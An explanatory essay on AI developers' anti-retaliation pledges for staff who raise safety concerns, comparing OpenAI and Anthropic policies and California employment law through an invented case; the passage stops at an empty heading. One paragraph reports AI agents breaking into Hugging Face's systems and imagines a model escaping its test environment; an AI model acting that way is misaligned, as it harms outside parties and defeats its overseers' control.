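# Anti-retaliation pledges for AI developer employees who raise safety concerns

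## What an anti-retaliation pledge is and why AI companies make one

An anti-retaliation pledge is a company's written promise not to punish staff for raising a concern in good faith. Large employers in many industries make such promises, usually with fraud or harassment in mind. AI developers adopted them late, and their pledges also cover the less familiar concern that a model is dangerous or that the company has skipped a precaution it publicly said it would take. Many of the people who could raise such concerns work in California, where an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason.

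In an invented case, Ruth has worked for 18 months as an evaluations engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco. Her team tests new models for dangerous abilities before release. A week before a launch, she opens the results folder for a test of whether the model could help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The folder is empty, although the launch checklist marks the test as complete. The company's published rules require the test before any release. There may be an innocent explanation, such as another team having run the test or someone senior having approved a substitute without her knowing. She has to decide whether to report what she found, and to whom.

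The published rules in Ruth's case are a safety framework, which sets out how a developer will test its most capable models and limit their risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

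Ruth makes an internal report if she tells her manager, the compliance team, the company hotline or the board. She acts in good faith if she reasonably believes the concern is real, even if it later turns out that another team did run the test. Retaliation is harmful treatment of an employee because that employee raised a concern, took part in an investigation or refused to do something wrong. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a manager can also retaliate by giving a poor rating or taking away interesting work. The hardest part is usually proving the cause, because companies often dismiss people or rate them poorly for unrelated reasons, and Ruth would have to show that her report led to the treatment.

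She works under at-will employment, the usual arrangement in the US. Either side may end the job at any time, and her employer can dismiss her for any reason the law does not forbid.

Much of her pay comes as shares that vest over four years, meaning that she comes to own them in instalments as long as she stays employed. After 18 months, most of the grant has not yet vested. The company is private, so she cannot sell her vested shares on a stock exchange. Her chance to sell comes when the company arranges a tender offer, in which holders may sell some of their shares. Real employees are in much the same position. Most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a news analysis from late 2025.

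### What insiders know and what a report costs them

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., June 2024), an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that the public depends on employees to raise safety concerns. According to the letter, AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but they have only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so the first evidence of a danger may exist only inside the company, as *Transformer* points out. Outside researchers can test a released model for dangerous abilities, but they cannot see the company's internal records.

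Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, put the case more harshly, arguing that a self-policing developer shares what it wants and hides the rest. Their main evidence is OpenAI's conduct after a swarm of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The writers are advocates for AI whistleblowers, and one company's record is weak evidence for a claim about all developers. Outsiders discovered both incidents without an insider's help, but only after the agents had got loose, whereas an employee could have given a warning beforehand.

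Such a warning may not concern anything illegal. Whistleblower law developed largely around reports of lawbreaking, such as an accountant reporting fraud, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are not yet regulated, which was one of the complaints in the 2024 letter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who foresaw, before the Hugging Face breach, that the model might escape its test environment and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether US law would have protected that person, because protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. A company can close this gap for its own staff by promising to protect anyone who raises an honest concern, whether or not it involves a legal breach.

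If Ruth is right and the company runs the test after all, many people who will never hear of her will benefit. But she is the one who may annoy her manager, be promoted more slowly, or at worst lose her job and unvested shares. If she stays silent, she faces roughly the same danger as everyone else. Someone in her place who weighed only her own interests would therefore keep quiet, even when reporting would plainly be better for everyone taken together. A pledge changes this calculation only if she believes it, because she then expects to lose less by reporting.

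*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, gives two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. In 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the insider had reported internally first. Of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had first reported internally. The second figure is the proportion of punished people who had gone to their employer first, not the chance that someone who does so will be punished. Since most people start with their employer, it would be high even if internal reports carried no extra risk. The gap between 75% and 95% does hint at some extra risk, probably because a manager cannot punish someone for a report the manager knows nothing about. But the two figures describe different sets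 of cases, they come from finance, and neither counts the employees who spoke up and were not punished.

Companies have their own reasons to want reports like Ruth's. Her employer would rather hear about the skipped test from her than from a regulator or a newspaper. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that well-built internal channels reduce misconduct and catch problems while they are small. When OpenAI (2026) announced a revision of its policy, the reason it gave was that rigorous debate helps make AI safe. Executives also worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and in the same statement OpenAI kept its ban on revealing them, except in disclosures that the law protects. Reputation is another motive. OpenAI first published its policy after a damaging public row over its non-disclosure agreements, and Transformer questioned how much of the document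 was public relations, as some of it probably was.

### Where a promise comes from

Ruth might find a promise in the safety framework. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to keeping a process for anonymous or named reports of noncompliance and to protecting the people who make them from retaliation. It also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Outsiders can see a promise made in the framework and complain if the company drops it. But such a promise tends to be narrow, because it protects reports that the company has broken the framework. The company can also rewrite the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting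 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

A separate company policy can cover more people and more kinds of concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it covers fraud and bullying as well as unsafe models. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example concern, so a person in Ruth's position at OpenAI would know that a skipped test was something to report. Again, the company writes the policy and can change it.

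The remaining source is a legal duty, which no company can edit. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of the most computationally intensive models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That very probably includes Ruth, who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a colleague in sales.

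Under SB 53, skipping a promised test can now also break California law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it, and the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic notes in the RSP that where SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, the company covers the requirements in separate compliance frameworks. A test could therefore appear in a company's best-known safety document but not in the one the state enforces, and Ruth would need to check which of them contains hers.

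### From an open letter to published policies

The letter of June 2024 set out what insiders wanted before any large AI developer had published a policy. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only serving employee to sign openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hilton and colleagues asked companies for four commitments:

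1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
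4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the boldest, but the signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

The first request responded to a recent practice at OpenAI, whose exit agreements had put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. Two members of Congress described the practice in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories making the request, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign such an agreement.

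OpenAI had already opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In the three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. This only partly met the four requests. Staff got a public promise that covered internal reports and an assurance that they could go to government agencies, but no independent organisation to turn to and no protection for going public. The January 2026 version of the policy is 13 pages long.

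Anthropic took longer. In November 2025 it had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's effort to grade AI companies on safety. The following month it published its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy", which covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public. AIWI credited the company with being the first to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. AIWI was right about the absence of a scandal, but California had enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, less than three months earlier, and AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July.

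Other developers were even slower. In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among those that had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still advised two Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. Its reviewers found Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality but thought the company was undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

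Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge, the oldest of those published, is now in dispute. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Ruth, like employees at other developers, could read both accounts before she decides what to do about the empty folder. She would want to know exactly what her company has promised her, whether she could enforce that promise in court, what her managers could still take from her without openly breaking it, and what has happened to people who reported before her.

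## What the published pledges promise and leave out

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large AI developers that had published a full policy on staff who raise safety concerns. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy dates from 12 January 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a revised RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, written to match version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it has since updated to version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute scored a version of the reporting policy dated 24 March.

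Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI revised its policy after people had raised concerns. The title is fair about breadth, since OpenAI's published policy protects more people and covers more kinds of concern. But Anthropic's wording gives an employee more help against a bad performance rating, which is one of the easiest punishments for a manager to use.

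| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members; cover for contractors is unclear |
| Concerns covered | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Good-faith test | Reasonable belief | Good faith or reasonable cause; no need for certainty |
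| Acts named as retaliation | Dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment, isolation | Include false accusations of poor performance and hindering earned benefits |
| Exceptions | Honest feedback or performance management | A general exceptions clause |
| Sanctions | Discipline, up to dismissal | Disciplinary consequences |
| Who hears a retaliation complaint | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an anonymous line | A manager or People Partner |
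| Follow-up | OpenAI "may" contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some cases close | General monitoring of compliance with the policy |
| Remedies for the victim | None specified | None specified |

### Who can rely on the promise, and for which concerns

Both policies cover Ruth because she is a current employee, but people who have left are less secure. OpenAI's policy covers anyone who provides services to the company, but its general definition omits former employees. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI ticked every category of protected person except former employees. The company can still harm people after they leave, since they may hold shares or need a reference. Where EU law requires it, OpenAI also protects former employees, job applicants, shareholders and people who help someone report a concern, in EU countries where it has at least 50 staff. The pledge could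 therefore protect someone who left a large OpenAI office in Ireland but not someone who left the San Francisco office.

Anthropic wrote its published policy for employees and board members. AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could also use the reporting channel, but was unsure how far the policy covered them or the extended workforce. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic listed former employees, contractors, suppliers and academic partners among the people it protects. It gave those answers before it had published any policy, so they may describe a different document.

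The skipped test would count under either policy, since both companies cover breaches of their own safety framework. A colleague of Ruth's might think a model was dangerous even though the company had run every required test. He could rely on the published pledge at OpenAI, but at Anthropic he would need a separate internal policy. Anthropic described that policy to the Future of Life Institute as broadly covering breaches of law, company policies and its own standards. It had said in its 2025 answers that the policy also covered credible safety concerns when no specific rule had been broken. That would include the colleague's concern, but outsiders cannot check the wording because Anthropic has not published the policy.

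OpenAI also protects people who help someone else raise a concern, who take part in an investigation, or who refuse to join in misconduct. For example, Ruth would be protected if she refused to sign a false launch checklist. Staff may go to a government body without telling the company first, and OpenAI names the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. Its general promise about external reports covers those made to public authorities, but not to journalists or private evaluation groups.

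Neither company requires employees to be right about their concerns. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It does not protect employees who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. OpenAI has dropped its 2024 assurance that it would protect people whose concerns proved unsubstantiated, although the reasonable-belief test should usually still protect them. It is less clear what happens to an employee who sincerely believes something on poor grounds, because her belief may not be reasonable even though she has not lied.

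Ruth would probably meet the policy's "reasonable belief" standard when she first reported the empty folder, but she might find it harder to meet if she kept pressing. Suppose Compliance replied that senior staff knew about the missing test and had decided to launch anyway. OpenAI lets Compliance conclude that a concern is about a business or policy decision and that the right people are dealing with it. In the same document, OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. If Ruth raised the matter again at the next launch meeting, her manager could argue that she merely disagreed and no longer reasonably believed it needed attention. Ruth could reply that OpenAI also promises to protect robust internal debate, and she would have the better argument if the company had never explained why it was safe to skip the test. But the policy does not make clear how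 long she may keep objecting.

Anthropic's policy defines protected activity as activity that the law protects, yet it lists internal reports of RSP noncompliance as an example. This leaves unclear whether it protects an employee who reports a breach of the RSP that is not also a breach of law. AIWI noticed the problem in the first published version and said that protection for these reports could rest on several legal bases. The more natural reading is that the policy does protect the employee, because a policy about RSP reports would achieve little if it left many of them unprotected. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising to protect these reports even where the law does not.

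The policy also separates informal conversations from formal reports. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that the February revision had created a way for staff to ask informally about possible RSP violations. This is useful to someone like Ruth, who may only want to know whether another team ran the test. However, many people will ask an informal question before they report anything, and a manager can take offence at the question. If Ruth's manager removed her from the project after she asked, the company could argue that she had not yet made a protected report. Anthropic would do better to protect informal questions and formal reports equally.

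### Acts that count as retaliation

The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy prohibited retaliation but did not define it. OpenAI now defines it as adverse action taken because an employee used her rights under the policy, or intended to deter people from raising concerns. The company lists attempted dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and harassment as obvious examples, and also includes subtler treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone. The subtler examples are valuable because a manager can leave an employee out of meetings without changing her pay or creating a formal record.

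The definition ends by stating that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". OpenAI has a good reason to want some exception, because without one, an employee who expected a bad review could raise a concern the week before and then call the review retaliation. But the wording is ambiguous, because "honest" could apply to both feedback and performance management or only to feedback. The better reading is that it applies to both, since the definition begins by covering any adverse action taken because of a report, and it would make little sense to then exclude dishonest ratings. Even so, a manager could quote the exception to defend a rating, and an employee might reasonably worry that the company would side with the manager.

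OpenAI's survey answers support the better reading. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that retaliation can include negative performance reviews and that its policy covers them. But it had given the institute the same explanation, word for word, in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), when its policy contained neither the definition nor the exception. OpenAI may therefore have reused an old answer without comparing it with the new text. Ruth would be safer if the policy said that a rating given because of a report is retaliation.

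Anthropic's policy comes closer to doing so. It names false accusations of poor performance as retaliation, so a manager cannot escape the ban just by calling a punishment a performance matter. It also names hindering earned benefits, which matters to employees who hold shares, although "earned" may not cover all of their shares. Ruth has earned her vested shares, but the company could argue that she has not yet earned the rest of her grant.

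### Complaints, checks and remedies

If Ruth believed that her manager had punished her for reporting, she could complain to Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line, because OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct. Under its policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a team, and normally provides an update within 30 days. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI does not say who that is. It could be the accused manager's own boss, who might have personally approved the rating Ruth was challenging.

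Anthropic's policy directs retaliation complaints to a manager or People Partner, an HR adviser to the team. The manager may be the person who retaliated, and the People Partner may have helped with the decision, since HR advisers normally advise managers on ratings and dismissals. The route for the original safety concern looks more independent. AIWI found that reports of RSP noncompliance went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Staff could also report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. The February revision added further channels.

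An Anthropic employee who is punished for reporting noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could try to report the retaliation through the same channels. The RSP commits the company to protecting people who report noncompliance, so punishing one of them is arguably another breach. Reporting it as a breach would let her avoid her own management chain, but she would have to realize this while worried about her job. Anthropic could make this easier by sending all retaliation complaints to someone outside the reporter's team.

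The exceptions clause in Anthropic's policy is another weak point, because an employee may wonder whether the company could make an exception to the ban on retaliation itself. Companies often include such clauses for practical reasons, such as letting someone else handle a report when the usual person is away. The separate commitment in the RSP offers some reassurance, because an exception to the reporting policy would not remove that commitment.

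OpenAI's follow-up check may also leave out people who report safety concerns. The company says that it "may" contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. It lists retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces as cases where it might do this, but not safety concerns, and it does not treat its review of those concerns as a formal investigation. So Ruth might get no check after reporting the skipped test. She could get one if she later complained of retaliation, but the harm would already have happened.

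A check after 45 days would also miss a poor rating given six months later. The Future of Life Institute's standard is at least 12 months of active monitoring, which would normally cover at least one annual review. Anthropic has promised ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy. These could reveal a pattern of retaliation across the company, but Anthropic has not promised to keep checking on each person who reports a concern.

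The companies say more about punishing a retaliator than about helping the victim. OpenAI threatens discipline up to dismissal. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy set out disciplinary consequences and a procedure for investigating retaliation claims. The institute's survey also had an option for concrete remedies, such as compensation, reinstatement or a transfer, but no company ticked it in July 2025, December 2025 or July 2026. If OpenAI dismissed a manager for giving Ruth a dishonest rating, it might well also correct the rating and pay her the bonus she had lost, but its policy would not entitle her to either.

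### How Ruth would fare

Suppose Ruth first mentions the empty folder to her manager over coffee, and he tells her to leave it alone. She makes a formal report two days later, the company runs the test, and the launch slips by a week. Four months later her manager gives her a low rating because she delivered a set of evaluations late. She did deliver them late, but two colleagues who also missed their deadlines, and who hadn't reported anything, received normal ratings.

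At OpenAI, Ruth should think carefully about how to describe her concern. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, which leads to an informal review. It treats violations of law and intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation. If she has reason to think someone knowingly marked the test complete when nobody had run it, she should say so. Otherwise, Compliance might treat her report as a disagreement about when to launch.

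She should also make the report in writing. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, and that is often the quickest way to get a test run. But if nobody writes down what she said, she may later struggle to show that her manager knew about it before he rated her. An anonymous report may keep her name from him, but if he works out who she is, he can deny that he knew. The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy banned staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The current version leaves out that ban, although OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the reporter.

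It would also be risky for Ruth to photograph the empty folder or email herself a copy of the checklist. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include exfiltrating internal information and taking documents outside its IT systems, unless the law protects the person who took them. In trying to prove that she was right, she could give the company a separate reason to discipline her. OpenAI gave mishandling sensitive information as its reason for the dismissals that Huo reported in October 2026. It would be safer for her to tell Compliance exactly where the records are and ask it to preserve them.

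At Anthropic, her written report would count, but the conversation over coffee might not. The manager's criticism is accurate, so she could not easily call it a false accusation of poor performance. She would have to argue that he punished her for something he overlooked in other people, and that he did so because of her report. At OpenAI she would need the same argument and would also have to deal with the exception for performance management. Her best evidence would be her colleagues' ratings, which she probably cannot see. Her manager has little reason to volunteer them, but an independent investigator could look at them.

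### What other developers have disclosed

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct includes a no-retaliation clause and covers both employees and the extended workforce, according to the Future of Life Institute. In its 2025 answers to the institute's survey, the company said its policies prohibited all seven forms of retaliation on the questionnaire, including negative performance reviews, exclusion from meetings and blacklisting within the industry. It also said it had disciplinary consequences and a procedure for investigating retaliation claims. In 2026 it reported no changes. If these answers are accurate, Google's internal rules are more explicit than OpenAI's published definition, but only people inside the company can read them and check for exceptions.

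Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to its staff but not to the public. In its public code of conduct, Meta promises not to retaliate. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and the reports will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk and an internal governance function. That may get a technical problem fixed quickly, but the senior people who receive a report may be responsible for the problem.

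Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, is a further reason for caution. She signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir. After Meta began arbitration, an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her case shows that Meta is willing to enforce an agreement against a critic after she has left. It did not involve an internal report about AI safety, so it does not show that Meta would punish Ruth for making one.

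xAI has published only a brief statement that employees can take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Its survey answers are inconsistent. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy prohibited five forms of retaliation, including dismissal and negative performance reviews. Later that year it told the Future of Life Institute that the policy explicitly prohibited none of the listed forms. xAI may have weakened the policy, or someone may simply have read the question more literally the second time. In both surveys the company said that it had no specific sanctions, procedures or remedies for retaliation. An xAI employee should ask for the text itself before relying on either answer.

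The Future of Life Institute does not score Microsoft, but it mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among many large companies that are very open about their internal whistleblowing systems, for instance by publishing annual statistics. Ruth could learn more from good statistics than from a pledge, particularly if they showed how many people who reported concerns later alleged retaliation and what the company did about it. None of the nine AI developers in the July 2026 index scored any points for tracking such outcomes.

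European rules have added some pressure to disclose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that develop AI models. According to the institute's summary, Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy readily available to them. A signatory could do this by publishing the policy on its website, but it could also share the policy only with its staff, so the measure may help Ruth without giving outsiders anything to examine.

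### How the Future of Life Institute scored the promises

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's anti-retaliation provisions from 0 to 10. Its latest ratings appeared in July 2026 and used evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares some of them with the institute's December 2025 ratings.

| Company | List of prohibited acts, December 2025 | List of prohibited acts, July 2026 | Good-faith test, July 2026 | 12 months of monitoring, July 2026 |
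|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Google | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the institute counts companies' survey answers as well as their published policies. OpenAI received 10 for its list of prohibited acts in December 2025, when its published policy gave harassment as its only example of retaliation. It had supplied the other examples in the survey. Meta rose from 0 to 10 after answering the survey, so at least part of its improvement probably came from telling the institute more rather than protecting staff better. Google's score also depends heavily on its own account of rules that outsiders cannot read.

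The scores also don't reflect differences in wording that would affect Ruth. Anthropic and OpenAI both get 10 for their lists, although only Anthropic names false accusations of poor performance and only OpenAI excludes performance management from its definition. The zeros for monitoring are more informative, because they show that no company could cite a promise to watch for retaliation for a full year after a case closed. A high score also doesn't mean that Ruth could enforce the promise in court. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly says it does and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

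## At-will employment and whether a pledge binds the company

Under section 2922 of California's Labor Code, a job with no fixed term "may be terminated at the will of either party on notice to the other". In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that this lets an employer dismiss an employee for any reason or none, with no required procedure except notice. The employer can treat similar employees differently and does not have to give anyone a warning or a fair evaluation first. If Ruth reported the empty results folder and her employer dismissed her a month later, the at-will rule would not require the employer to tell her why.

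California law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, but the duty protects only what the two sides have actually agreed. It cannot add a limit on dismissal that the contract lacks, so it may not stop Ruth's company from ignoring its own pledge. The court applied this rule against John Guz, who relied on the duty to challenge his layoff from the engineering company Bechtel after more than 20 years there.

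At-will employment is only the default, however. An employer and an employee can agree to restrict dismissal in some situations and leave the employer free in others. This helps Ruth, because she would have to prove only that the company had agreed not to dismiss her for raising a concern, not that it needed a good reason for any dismissal.

### When a written policy becomes part of the contract

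Ruth would have the simplest case if her signed employment contract contained the pledge. She would then have to show that the company had broken it and that she had lost pay or something else of value. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their pledges as company policies, so an employee would usually have to argue that the policy had become an implied term of her contract, meaning one both sides had accepted through their conduct.

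Daniel Foley, who managed the Los Angeles branch of a computer services company, made this kind of argument after reporting a concern internally. According to his complaint, he told a vice-president in January 1983 that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The vice-president told him to forget what he had heard. In March, two days after the company paid him a merit bonus, the supervisor made him choose between resigning and being fired.

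In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed Foley to sue for breach of an implied contract. He alleged nearly seven years of promotions and good reviews, repeated oral assurances that his job was safe, and written guidelines that required seven steps before a dismissal. Courts consider such evidence together, along with industry customs.

Ruth has worked for her employer for only 18 months, and nobody has assured her that her job is safe, so she would have to rely almost entirely on the written policy. Guz ended up in the same position, because the California Supreme Court held that long service, raises and good reviews do not create a right to stay. But it also held that formal policies an employer circulates to its staff can support a strong inference that both sides treat them as terms of the job. Even Bechtel's layoff guidelines, which went mainly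 to supervisors, might have become part of Guz's contract, partly because they were long, formal and detailed. OpenAI's 13-page policy looks at least as much like a commitment, since it applies to all staff and in it the company says it "will protect you from Retaliation".

But the court found that Bechtel's policies, which described how the company would deal with poor performers and choose people for layoff, did not restrict its right to close a whole unit. Bechtel was therefore free to abolish Guz's six-person team, even if it did so partly because it was unhappy with the team's work. Ruth would have better wording to rely on at OpenAI, where the pledge covers any adverse action taken because of a report. Closing her team to get rid of her for reporting would break the pledge, but she would have to prove that this was the reason.

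An implied term can protect an employee from demotion as well as dismissal. In *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1995), two employees persuaded a jury that their employer had impliedly agreed not to demote them without good cause. The California Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that judges should not enforce such agreements. Ruth could therefore make the same argument if her manager demoted her. If she won, she could recover lost earnings but not punitive damages, because California allows only contract remedies for breach of an employment contract, even when the breach is in bad faith.

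A promise to dismiss people only for good cause would not necessarily protect Ruth better than an anti-retaliation pledge. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law, cites a 1998 case in which an employer defeated a good-cause claim because its investigation had been appropriate, though not perfect. Under that approach, a company that investigated Ruth for mishandling documents might win even if it reached the wrong conclusion. An anti-retaliation pledge would let her ask why the company decided to investigate her.

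### Signed letters, disclaimers and rewritten policies

The biggest obstacle is probably Ruth's offer letter. Brook Dore moved from Colorado to Los Angeles for an advertising job after interviewers told him that the agency wanted "a long-term fix, not a Band-Aid". He then signed a letter confirming that his employment was at will, and the agency dismissed him about two years later. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the letter defeated his claim to an implied agreement requiring good cause for dismissal. Ruth has very probably signed something similar, and her employer would argue that it can dismiss her for any reason, including her report.

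Ruth would have two replies. First, Dore claimed that the agency could dismiss him only for good cause, which directly contradicts at-will employment. A promise not to dismiss someone for one particular reason contradicts it much less. Second, Dore accepted that a signed letter overrides promises made before it or at the same time, but Ruth's employer may have issued its pledge after she joined. Both arguments are reasonable, but Dore's case did not involve an anti-retaliation pledge, and Ruth could not count on a court accepting either. The second would be much weaker if her letter said that only a document signed by a senior executive could change her at-will status.

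A disclaimer in a staff handbook is less of a problem. Bechtel's policy told employees they had no agreements guaranteeing continuous service, but the court said this was only one piece of evidence. Courts had earlier reasoned that an employer should not be able to use a disclaimer to abandon promises it had made for its own benefit and wanted employees to rely on. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) gives the example of the Salvation Army, which failed to overturn a judgment for breach of an implied contract even though several of its handbooks described the job as at will.

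Some employers strengthen their disclaimers by asking staff to sign a form confirming they received the handbook. The California Court of Appeal (2015) quoted two forms that an employee named Kenyon signed. In 1986 he agreed that his employer could change its policies in its "sole and absolute discretion", and in 1992 he acknowledged that either side could end the job at will. Ruth should check what she signed, or clicked to accept, in her first week.

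Even without such a form, an employer can usually withdraw a policy. The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) concerned a job-security policy that a telephone company had issued to its managers in 1986. The court held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it leaves vested benefits alone. The federal appeals court that had requested the ruling applied it in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* decision and found that the company could end the policy.

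An AI developer could probably withdraw its anti-retaliation pledge for future reports in the same way. It would have more difficulty justifying Ruth's dismissal under wording it changed after she reported the missing test. She could argue that she had already done what the old promise invited her to do. The Pacific Bell ruling does not settle whether she would be right.

### Relying on the promise

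Ruth could also argue that the company must keep its promise because she acted on it, a claim called promissory estoppel. She would have to prove that the promise was clear, that she reasonably relied on it in a way the company should have expected, and that she suffered a loss as a result. OpenAI asks staff to raise concerns and promises to protect those who do, so an employee there seems to have a good chance of proving the first two.

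She might find it harder to show that she had relied on the pledge. If she would have reported the missing test anyway, the promise did not change what she did. It would help to state in her report that she was making it under the policy and relying on the company's promise of protection.

Ruth's offer letter could also weaken her estoppel claim. Dore also sued for fraud, claiming that the agency had lured him to Los Angeles with promises it never intended to keep. The California Supreme Court rejected that claim because he had signed the at-will letter and so could not reasonably have believed that the agency had promised him long-term employment. Ruth's employer could make the same argument, since estoppel also requires reasonable reliance. She could answer that Dore had only vague remarks from interviews, while she had a specific written promise covering what she did.

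### Dismissal against public policy

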